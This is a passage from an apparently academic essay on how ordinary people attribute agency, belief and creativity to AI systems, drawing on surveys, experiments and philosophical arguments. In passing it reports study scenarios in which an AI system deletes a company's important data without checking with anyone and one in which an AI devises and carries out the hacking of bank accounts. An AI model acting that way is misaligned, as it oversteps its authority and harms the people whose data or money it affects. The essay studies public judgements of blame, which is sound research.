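Dreksler and colleagues also asked about responsibility, but only for AI systems that people were confident had subjective experience. Large majorities of both groups agreed that such systems should be held accountable for their actions, treat others well, and behave honestly and fairly. The least popular proposals were to give them autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, or a claim to energy and maintenance. Leibo and colleagues' phrase "sanctionability without suffrage" fits these answers. Because the question assumed experience, the answers don't show whether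 people think accountability requires it, and they don't conflict with Noh's finding.

In a 2024 survey, most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to match human performance as a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book. Most AI researchers didn't think experience was necessary for any of the tasks on the list. Someone who shares the public's view could therefore take good performance in one of these roles as a sign of experience, but someone who shares the researchers' view would not. The survey can't show what either group thinks now that AI systems work for days at a time and settle old mathematical problems.

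### After talking to a chatbot

People who have just used the same system can disagree about whether it is an agent. Anicker, who regards agency as a licence that others grant, ran an experiment with ChatGPT together with Florian Golo Flaßhoff, published as a chapter of Bauer and Schiele's *AI and Common Sense* (2024). Timaite and Castelle report that, in a questionnaire afterwards, some of those who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not.

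Timaite and Castelle see this disagreement as support for their view that agency is something people ascribe to a system, not a property of the system. We would expect people to disagree if that view were right, but disagreement alone doesn't show that it is. People also disagree about whether fish feel pain, and few of us conclude that a fish's pain depends on the observer.

A questionnaire given only after a conversation cannot show that the conversation changed anyone's mind about whether chatbots are agents, because some people may have already thought they were. Researchers would have to ask the same people before and after, then look for how those who changed their minds differed from the rest, such as whether the chatbot had disagreed with them.

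Anicker is leading a project on this from April 2025 to March 2028. *Large Language Models as communicative actors*, a page from DIID, his research institute in Düsseldorf, describes plans for experiments on whether a chatbot has more influence on people who see it as an agent. The project is also meant to develop measures of both implicit and explicit attributions of agency. The two could differ, since someone who ticks "no agency at all" may still apologise to a chatbot for interrupting it.

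### Other languages and cultures

Ladak et al. and Dreksler et al. both sampled the public only in the United States, so neither survey shows whether people elsewhere would answer differently.

Anthropologists have indirect evidence from grammar about how people think of agency. In English, "the boy" has the same form in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", though he did something in the first case and something happened to him in the second. Speakers of ergative languages mark these two roles differently. Timaite and Castelle cite Alessandro Duranti's work on Samoan, where these markers can sometimes give a clue to whom speakers regard as an agent. They think such evidence supports the claim that agency is a social concept in many different cultures.

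The grammar shows that the distinction between doing and happening matters to many people besides philosophers of action. It doesn't show that being an agent is a social standing, since many languages also mark whether something is alive, and being alive doesn't depend on anyone granting it. Grammar also doesn't always match belief. An English speaker can say that the wind opened the door without thinking the wind had a plan.

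Language may still affect what people notice. Caitlin Fausey, Lera Boroditsky and colleagues found that speakers of some languages are more likely to mention who caused an accident when they describe it, and that this difference predicts how well people remember who it was. Their experiments were not about AI systems, but if the same held for machines, speakers of one language might remember what the car did in a crash, while speakers of another might remember mainly that a cyclist was hurt.

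People often suggest that Japan is different because of its animist traditions, and Bauer and Schiele's book includes a chapter by Mikihito Tanaka on "techno-animism" there. But we can't infer how an individual would rate a vacuum cleaner's ability to plan from a tradition of treating objects as having spirits. We would need to ask matched samples in several countries the same questions, carefully translated.

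### Do people mean it?

After a month with a chatbot called Day, one user said, "It has a mind of its own." Her remark opens *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, a 2026 paper on how people use such chatbots. She could have meant it as a considered opinion about the software, or only as a figure of speech, the kind people use about a shopping trolley with a bad wheel.

Strong feelings for a chatbot don't show that a person believes it has a life of its own. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, studied users of ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, and found people who were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, explain such cases as make-believe, in which users pretend that the system has a life of its own, including things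 it does while nobody is looking. On their account, this pretence can produce and sustain real emotions, just as a reader can grieve for a character without thinking that anyone has died.

Edoardo Datteri, an Italian researcher who studies how people understand robots, uses the term "folk-ontological stances" for what ordinary people take to be real when they talk about a robot's mind. Suppose a woman says that her robotic vacuum cleaner thinks the hall is clean. She could hold any of these views:

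- Realism: the cleaner really has that belief.
- Eliminativism: it has no beliefs at all.
- Reductionism: something that isn't mental makes her remark true, such as an entry in the cleaner's map.
- Fictionalism: the cleaner has the belief only within a story that she is playing along with.
- Agnosticism: she has no view on the matter.

Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision about how to talk rather than a belief about the robot. To predict that the robot cleaner will go to the kitchen next, an instrumentalist says that it thinks the hall is clean. She accepts the sentence for that purpose, as someone might accept a premise for the sake of argument.

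All these people could make the same prediction about the kitchen, so we can't tell which view someone holds from how well they predict using Dennett's intentional stance. For Datteri, attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it. If he is right, someone who only talks as if the robot cleaner had beliefs hasn't attributed any to it. Folk attribution in the wider sense includes both talking this way and judging that the robot has beliefs, so researchers have to ask about each separately.

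### Asking people directly

In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, including Datteri (2026), ran a small pilot study asking people whether robots have thoughts and intentions. They recruited 67 Swedish speakers, with a median age of 27, and excluded one who failed a control question. They avoided the word "mind" because it might suggest feelings as well as intentions. Participants chose the statement closest to their own view: that today's robots "have thoughts and intentions", that they "lack genuine thoughts and intentions", or that the participant didn't know whether robots have them.

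Of the 66 participants, 47 said that today's robots don't have thoughts and intentions, 16 said they didn't know and three said that they do. Asked whether robots could have them in principle, including future robots, 34 said no, 20 didn't know and 12 said yes. So at least 13 people who denied that existing robots have thoughts and intentions didn't rule them out for all robots.

People who said robots cannot think mostly explained that robots are programmed, or that they lack consciousness or a biological basis for thought. Some allowed that a robot could simulate thinking. Those who said robots can think tended to say that it depends on how one defines thinking. Philosophers disagree about the same points.

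Thellman and colleagues then had everyone consider 15 statements, such as that thinking requires a nervous system or that bacteria can think, and asked again about robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before. The researchers take this as a sign that people were reporting beliefs, which tend to resist revision, rather than positions they had taken just for the study. This is only a hint, as the researchers acknowledge, because a short list of general statements gives nobody a strong reason to change their mind, and people may also want to appear consistent.

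### Literal and figurative uses

People are much more willing to use mental terms when they have to explain what a robot is doing. In 2019, Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed people sequences of pictures of iCub, a humanoid robot, and had them move a slider towards the more plausible of two descriptions. For example, the choice might be between iCub sorting cubes by colour and iCub wanting to keep a cube. Overall, people slightly favoured the mechanical descriptions, but they chose the mental ones nearly half the time.

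Those who think people don't mean it literally when they say a machine "wants" or "knows" something can explain this in three ways. The words may have a limited technical sense when we use them of machines, as "memory" does when we buy a computer. We may also use them out of habit, because we have spent our lives talking about people and the words come out without much thought when something behaves a bit like a person. Or we may be expressing our own feelings, so that "the poor thing is frightened" is really about the speaker's sympathy.

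None of these explanations fits the evidence very well for words connected with agency, such as "know", "believe" and "decide". If people spoke purely from habit, the details of the machine shouldn't matter, but Kneer and Stuart found that people's willingness to say a robot knew something was correlated with their awareness of what it could detect and work out. People are also much less willing to credit robots with artistic beliefs and intentions than with ordinary ones, which suggests that they think about each case. Sympathy is a poor explanation too, because people had little reason to feel sorry for most of the robots in these experiments.

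It is harder to rule out that people use "know" in a special technical sense when they talk about robots. Several experiments have found that people process the behaviour of robots and humans in similar ways, which is some evidence against this. But someone could process both in the same way and still believe that the word truly applies only to humans. The evidence makes it likely that many people use "know" of a robot in much the ordinary sense, but it doesn't make it likely that they would defend that use if asked.

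Sympathy better explains why people use words for feelings when they talk about machines. People are more willing to attribute emotions to a robot that keeps lonely people company than to one that works in a shop, even when both have the same technical abilities. Viewers also show bodily signs of distress when they watch a film of someone hurting a robot dinosaur that whimpers. People may be describing a machine when they say it decided something but reacting to it when they say it is sad, which is another reason to keep attributions of agency separate from attributions of consciousness.

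Marchesi's participants often chose mental descriptions, yet nearly all of Thellman's declined to say that robots have thoughts and intentions. The word "genuine" probably explains part of this difference. A reductionist who thinks that a robot's intention is just a state of its program might say that the robot intends to pick up a cube but agree that it lacks genuine intentions. Marchesi's participants also had only two descriptions to choose between, and neither committed them to a general view about robots.

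### What the answers can't tell us

A scale from 0 to 100 encourages people to treat agency as a quantity, but Thellman and colleagues mention the objection that having a mind may not come in degrees. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but they don't identify the people who don't know, who were about a quarter of Thellman's participants when the question was about today's robots. Answers on the scale are also ambiguous. One person might answer 39 because she thinks Cicero plans quite well, another because she is 39% sure that it plans at all, and a third because she has no idea and wants to stay below the middle.

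The descriptions can also supply part of the answer. Ladak and colleagues told people that AgentGPT "can achieve complex goals" and then asked how far it could work towards goals. People still rated it well below an ant, so they weren't just repeating the description. But the descriptions of the other systems emphasised other things, such as empathy for Replika and cleaning for the Roomba, so some of the differences between systems may be differences between their descriptions. People with little experience of AI also hold a system more responsible when a sentence presents it as acting rather than as an instrument, while people with more experience don't seem to be affected. Chen and colleagues also raised ratings of language models with a video of less than five minutes.

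Many respondents know little about what they are rating. Nearly everybody has met a toddler, but few people have played Diplomacy against Cicero. About two-thirds of the participants in Thellman and colleagues' study said they had limited or no experience of robots and AI. The researchers found no significant association between experience and stance, but they could easily have missed one because only about five participants rated their experience as high.

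## Whether ordinary attributions count as evidence

Most people once called whales fish. That was excellent evidence of how they used the word "fish" and poor evidence of whether whales had gills. Ordinary judgements about machines need the same care. If nine people out of ten called an AI system an agent, their answers could be evidence of at least four things:

- Meaning: what people use words such as "agent", "decide" and "try" to pick out.
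- Capacities: whether the system can do what an agent has to be able to do.
- Standing: whether the system has a place among those who hold one another to account.
- Treatment: how people will behave towards the system, for example whether they will trust it or blame it.

### What the words mean

The philosopher Frank Jackson argues that philosophers can't explain what something is without studying the ordinary concept of it. *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a handout from a Harvard seminar, sets out his argument in steps. Applied to agents, it runs:

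1. Anyone who believes in agents, and also thinks physics describes the whole world, owes an account of how physical facts make something an agent.
2. To give that account, they have to say what counts as an agent.
3. To say what counts as an agent, they have to study the ordinary concept, or they will be answering a question that nobody else asked.
4. So anyone who believes in agents has to study the ordinary concept.

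Jackson compares this to the work of bounty hunters, who are looking for a person but need to study the wanted poster first.

The poster might be wrong about the person. Jackson lets theorists correct some of what people believe about agents, but he thinks a theorist who rejects too much has changed the subject. The handout distinguishes the claim that ordinary beliefs limit what agency could be from the stronger claim that they define it. An example from *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) shows why the weaker claim is easier to accept. Kelp turned out not to be a plant, so people were wrong to call it one. But ordinary usage still helps to show which scientific category best matches the word "plant", since a category that left out many of the things people call plants would be a poor match.

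Jackson treats people's judgements about cases as data. He looks for the hypothesis that makes best sense of them all, not the one most people favour, and discounts some first reactions. If someone says a thermostat thinks it's cold, then laughs when asked whether it really thinks, both responses are data, but the laugh is probably better evidence.

"Agent" is an awkward word to study through ordinary usage, because in everyday English it usually means an estate agent or a spy. Verbs such as "decide" and "try" are more useful, but experts sometimes give ordinary words a technical sense. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that by the late twentieth century computers could "think and remember". They point out that if he meant thinking in the ordinary sense, AI researchers achieved their greatest ambition decades ago.

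People in different cultures may also judge machines differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Spatola and colleagues asked people to interpret scenes of humans with robots. Among East Asian participants, animistic beliefs were associated with a greater readiness to attribute thought to robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants it was the other way round. This doesn't show that the two groups mean different things by "thought", since people can share a concept, such as that of a witch, and disagree about whether anything fits it.

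### Attributions that predict

In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) draw on Dennett's intentional stance. They think we should ask when it would be reasonable to treat a language model as if it understood, rather than whether it "really" does.

Suppose a developer says her AI agent wants the tests to pass, and correctly predicts how it will respond to dozens of changes in its tools and instructions. Her success would be a remarkable coincidence unless something in the system functioned roughly like a goal. This is the best reason to think ordinary attributions can be evidence of capacities.

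Her success would mean much less if she had predicted only what the agent does under normal conditions. The Sphex wasp checks its nest before dragging its prey inside, which looks prudent. But in the story philosophers tell, if someone moves the prey a short distance during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, over and over. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) gives this wasp as an example of a rigid routine that looks like intelligence. An observer who had seen only undisturbed wasps could have predicted their behaviour very well by assuming they were careful.

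Most survey answers don't include a prediction. A respondent who has read two sentences about an AI system and rates its ability to plan at 39 out of 100 hasn't risked being wrong about anything it will do.

### The debunking argument

Sceptics try to explain such answers in a way that has nothing to do with the machine's capacities:

1. People judge that an AI system is an agent because of cues such as a face, a voice or fluent conversation.
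2. Designers can give a system these cues without giving it the capacities of an agent.
3. So people would make the same judgement whether or not the system had those capacities.
4. If people would make a judgement whether or not it was true, their making it is no evidence that it is true.
5. So the fact that people call an AI system an agent is no evidence that it has the capacities of one.

The first step has plenty of support, including the experiments with cardboard triangles and cheating robots. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. They also discuss Justin Barrett's suggestion that evolution made people too quick to detect agents, because missing a predator was far more dangerous than mistaking a bush in the wind for one.

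The second step is also true of many cues. Companies choose a chatbot's name and voice and can have it speak in the first person. McLaughlin and Rose explain that manufacturers tend to make humanoid robots look like cute toys because people find nearly human ones creepy. A robot's friendly face is therefore evidence of what its makers thought would sell.

But the third step doesn't follow, because a judgement can depend entirely on cues and still be reliable where those cues usually accompany the real thing. Looking at a banknote is a decent way to tell whether it is real, even though forgers can print convincing ones, because most notes in circulation are real. The same method would be nearly useless in a town full of forgeries.

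Fluent language used to be a reliable cue. Descartes thought that no machine could use words appropriately in as wide a range of circumstances as people can, and for more than three centuries nobody built one that came close. Language models have changed this. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that when an animal behaves as if it were in pain, we don't suppose it learned to by imitating creatures in pain. A language model did learn from the words of such creatures, so its statement that something hurts is weaker evidence of pain than an animal's behaviour.

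Imitation makes less difference when the cue is an achievement. A model can copy the way people say "I've fixed it", but if the program runs correctly afterwards, something did fix it. If the model fixed it by dropping a failed plan and trying another, it did part of what theories such as Dung's require of an agent. A judgement based on this cue isn't vulnerable to the debunking argument in the way that one based on a friendly voice is.

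People do sometimes respond to relevant features. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment about a human and an AI system that make money by hacking bank accounts. When one asked only for money and the other devised and carried out the hacking, participants blamed the hacker more, even when it was the AI. When one ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. Their judgements were therefore partly sensitive to who chose the means and partly biased towards blaming a person.

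McLaughlin and Rose's own experiments also count against the idea that people react only to behaviour. The experiments described robots made of silicon and steel that were disposed to behave exactly like certain living beings. People mostly denied that the robots would have the sensations they attributed to the living beings. These judgements were about feeling rather than agency, and about imaginary robots, but they show that people consider what they know about a machine as well as how it acts.

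### "It only predicts the next word"

Sceptics also offer another debunking argument, that a language model works by predicting the next word, so there is no need to suppose that it has beliefs or goals. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the sceptic's explanation competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs, so that nobody could accept both, and is the better of the two.

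They doubt that the explanations usually compete. We can explain a person's behaviour by her brain cells without denying that she wanted coffee. Similarly, a model may have to reason to predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is..." The sceptic's explanation also fits every possible output equally well, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do next. But if we suppose that a model can keep track of what other people believe, we can predict that it will pass new tests of that ability, and we can find out if we are wrong.

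Grzankowski and colleagues think the sceptic has a stronger case against attributions of consciousness, because training on people's descriptions of their feelings may be enough to explain why a model produces such descriptions. They therefore recommend giving more weight to ordinary attributions of undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires in a thin sense, than to attributions of consciousness or moral agency. By the same reasoning, an ordinary judgement that an AI system is pursuing a goal deserves more weight than a judgement that it is to blame for what it did.

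### How much an attribution should change our minds

The banknote example suggests that we need to know how often people call something an agent when it isn't one. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this error rate affects the strength of ordinary attributions as evidence.

Suppose other evidence gives a machine a 20% chance of being an agent. Suppose also that people call true agents agents 90% of the time, and that they say the same of lifelike non-agents 60% of the time. If a person calls this machine an agent, the chance that it is one becomes

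(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The judgement has hardly told us anything. If people made the mistake with only 10% of lifelike non-agents, the same judgement would raise the chance to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

People recognise true agents equally well in both cases, so the whole difference comes from false alarms. A company that gives its products more convincing voices raises the false-alarm rate, which makes everybody's judgements less informative, including the correct ones.

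With these numbers, a refusal to call a machine an agent can be more informative than an attribution, because people attribute agency so readily. If people mistake 60% of lifelike non-agents for agents and someone still says that this machine isn't one, the probability that it is an agent falls from 20% to about 6%.

Agreement helps only if people reach their judgements separately. If ten people called the machine an agent and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that it is one would rise from 20% to about 94%, even with the 60% false-alarm rate. But if all ten were reacting to the same pleasant voice, their agreement might be no better evidence than one person's judgement, and the chance would stay near 27%. A large survey therefore isn't necessarily better evidence about a machine than a small one, though it is better evidence about what the public thinks.

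Nobody knows how often people judge correctly whether an AI system is an agent. To measure this, researchers would need a set of machines already sorted correctly into agents and non-agents, and they disagree about how to sort them. They could at least measure how well people recognise a narrower capacity, such as a system's ability to change its method when the old one stops working.

### Standing and treatment

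False alarms are less of a problem if the question is about a system's standing. On the status view, people's attributions help make the system an agent, so asking people is an obvious way to find out whether it is one. But even if people act on their answers, an institution may not recognise the standing individuals are willing to give.

In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors descriptions of accidents involving generative AI, such as the loss of a company's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the system itself. Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the main checks, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first".

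American law doesn't let an AI system bear fault, so Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 cases in which people had blamed the system, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than all to the company. Part of this may be because people increased everybody's share in proportion. With that taken into account, fault still shifted towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 cases. A victim with a larger share of the fault usually receives less compensation, so blaming the system could cost an injured person money.

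These jurors didn't necessarily think of AI systems as agents. How much fault they assigned to the system was at most weakly related to how much they thought the AI systems they used could plan and control themselves (correlation 0.12, which could be due to chance). Blame is therefore poor evidence that people see a system as an agent, and even weaker evidence that it is one.

Attributions can also affect the people who make them. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, several studies have found that people feel less in control when they think an AI system has more agency, even if their actual control is the same. *Generative Confidants* (2026), which is about people who turn to AI for emotional support, warns that mistaking a chatbot for a moral agent may encourage blind trust. These effects give chatbot designers and regulators good reason to study attributions, whether or not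 the attributions are true.

### Whether to ask the experts instead

People are easily misled by a voice, but asking those who understand the machines doesn't settle the question, because experts disagree too. Wong divides the academic literature on whether artificial systems can act into sceptics and believers. Freire and colleagues add that experts often use words such as "understands" for AI systems, and so assume what they are supposed to be finding out.

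The computer scientist Rainer Rehak argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025) that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, because agency requires intentions of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a conscious decision and responsibility. Like Timaite and Castelle, he also worries that talk of agents diverts attention from the organisations responsible.

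His claim that AI systems have no internal representations is factual, and there is good evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained a separate program to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The program was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the model seems to have represented the board internally without being given a description of it.

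Rehak's claim that agency requires a conscious decision is different, because it is about the concept of agency. The opinion of an engineer who builds language models should count for more than a passer-by's on whether a system stores information between tasks, but not on whether something could act without being conscious.

### Changing the concept

The ordinary concept of an agent may not be good enough for AI. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. We might then do better to design new concepts, a practice philosophers call conceptual engineering.

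Several researchers have already started to revise the terminology. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes a growing preference for "agentic" over "agent", and gives four conditions for calling a system agentic: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. Freire, van Lier and colleagues propose "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some operational autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. Rehak would replace "autonomous driving" with "automated driving".

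Using these terms can prevent misunderstandings, but it can also assume an answer to a disputed question without arguing for it. Freire and colleagues want a term that recognises what AI systems can do without implying that they have human-like intentions. But many people will take "tool" to mean that the system has no goals of its own, so the word doesn't leave the question open. The Harvard handout makes a related criticism of Jackson, who allows us to replace the ordinary concept of free action with a similar one if the ordinary one turns out to be unworkable. According to the handout, this would introduce a new word that sounds the same as the old one, rather than correct what people believe about free action.

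Knowing the most about a subject doesn't necessarily give someone the authority to make such a change. In 1818 a New York law required the inspection of fish oil, and a jury had to decide whether that included whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales weren't fish, but the jury found that whale oil was fish oil, and the legislature then changed the law. Mitchill knew far more about whales than the jurors did, but they had to decide what the term covered in the statute, and only the legislature could rewrite the statute.

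Similarly, a technical paper can use any definition of "agent" that it states, and a parliament can define the word for the purposes of a law, but neither definition settles what everyone else was asking about. Yablo's *Red, Bitter, Best*, a review of Jackson's book, explains why this matters for words that guide how we act, such as "right" and "reasonable". We want to be able to disagree about what is right, so we should accuse someone of meaning something different by the word only as a last resort. Someone may yet show us that we have all been unreasonable, but we couldn't learn this from her if we dismissed her as misusing the word.

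"Agent" is partly a word of this kind, because people who call something an agent often then trust it or hold it to account. Nobody should be able to win an argument about whether a product is an agent just by redefining the word, whether it's a company saying that "agent" now means whatever its product does or a sceptic saying that only living things count. Anyone who proposes a new concept should say what it is for and leave people a way to ask the old question.

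### Is generative AI creative?

A debate about creativity tests how much ordinary usage can prove. Many philosophers hold that creativity requires intentional agency, by which they mean consciously pursuing a goal. Berys Gaut imagines someone who accidentally knocks over paints, which spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful picture. The picture is original and valuable, but the person hasn't been creative.

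Generative AI makes things that people find original and valuable, but many theorists deny that it acts intentionally. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) divides the responses into two camps. Denialists keep the requirement that creativity involve intentional action and say that AI is only pseudo-creative. Accommodationists, including Peter Langland-Hassan and Tom McClelland in work from 2026, want an account on which AI can be creative.

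Pearson and colleagues take the accommodationist side, partly because of how people talk. They counted uses of the phrase "creative AI" in books and online news up to 2022, and compared them with uses of "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Use of "creative AI" in books rose steeply from about 2017. They accept that some writers who used the phrase may have been denying that AI is creative, or may not have thought about it much.

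The phrase "creative AI" is also ambiguous, unlike "creative musician". It can mean AI for design or music, just as "medical AI" means AI for medicine, so a writer can use it without calling any machine creative. Counting uses of "AI agent" would be even less informative, because it is now the usual name for a type of product, and people can use the name without believing that the product is an agent.

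Pearson and colleagues' better evidence is that some theorists call AI creative while explicitly denying that it is conscious. A denialist can't say that these theorists mistakenly assume a conscious intention. Their usage counts against the claim that "creative" implies conscious agency by definition, especially since philosophers had supported that claim mainly by appealing to how people use the word. But it doesn't show that any AI system is creative, let alone an agent.

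Pearson and colleagues propose deciding whether something is creative by asking whether it has the ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Conscious intention is good evidence of this ability, because a painter who says what she is going to paint and then paints it probably didn't do so by luck. Repeated success and changing course when something goes wrong are also evidence. Even a single work can be enough. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but she planned it and solved many problems in writing it, so we can be confident that she could have written another.

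This account doesn't require consciousness for creativity, but it still explains why Gaut's spilled paint isn't creative. It also moves the question from what people call the system to what the system can do, which makes the counts of phrases much less important. This is an advantage because Pearson and colleagues recognise that marketing may be changing how people talk about AI. If a theory of creativity had to fit usage regardless of what caused it, advertisers could make their products creative by getting people to call them creative.

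Their assumption that AI can't represent what it will make before making it is harder to accept now. An AI agent can write a plan, follow it and revise it. This doesn't show that the agent has conscious intentions, but it is a reason not to treat creativity as a clear case of something machines have without any intention.

### When an attribution deserves weight

Ordinary attributions are better evidence after long acquaintance, because the machine has had more chances to do something that doesn't fit them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines a lifelong pen-pal whom we have never met. We would have no doubt that he had a mind, and Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to change our view just because he turned out to be a machine. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that mostly turned people's statements into questions, makes a good impression only briefly. The philosophers Herman Cappelen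 and Josh Dever think that language models differ from ELIZA because the impression they make lasts. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only make the illusion stronger.

Spending a long time with a system therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. A person could talk to a companion chatbot every evening for a year without putting it in a situation where a real agent would behave differently from an imitation. A developer who keeps changing her AI agent's tools and instructions may learn more in a week.

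She also shouldn't make too much of one failure. Language models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model receives the word in chunks rather than as separate letters. People make odd mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though the ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they can't understand a question. Failures count for more when they form a pattern that a simple routine would explain.

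A judgement also deserves more weight if the person making it knows how the system works. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes people who had configured their own AI companions and still experienced them as independent. One woman had mentioned that she regretted not attending a certain school. When a scheduled program later activated her companion, it searched the school's website without being asked. She knew the activation was automatic, but said that what it wanted to do was "something he decided at that moment".

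She had correctly separated what she had programmed from what she hadn't, so her remark is better evidence than the same words from someone who thought everything the companion did was spontaneous. But she was also fond of it, and a single search could have come from a simple rule to look up whatever a user mentions. She could test this by mentioning several regrets and seeing whether it searched for some and not others in a way that fitted the information it had about her.

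The best cues are hard for a system to produce without the capacity in question. Apologies and expressions of interest are poor cues because the training text is full of them. Getting around an obstacle that nobody had mentioned is a better one. Having several judges also helps, if they have seen different evidence and aren't selling a product or relying on the machine for companionship.

If such people say that an AI agent is trying to make a program faster, and their predictions stay accurate after someone changes the task, their judgement is good evidence that the agent has a goal in the minimal sense, but much weaker evidence that the goal is the agent's own.
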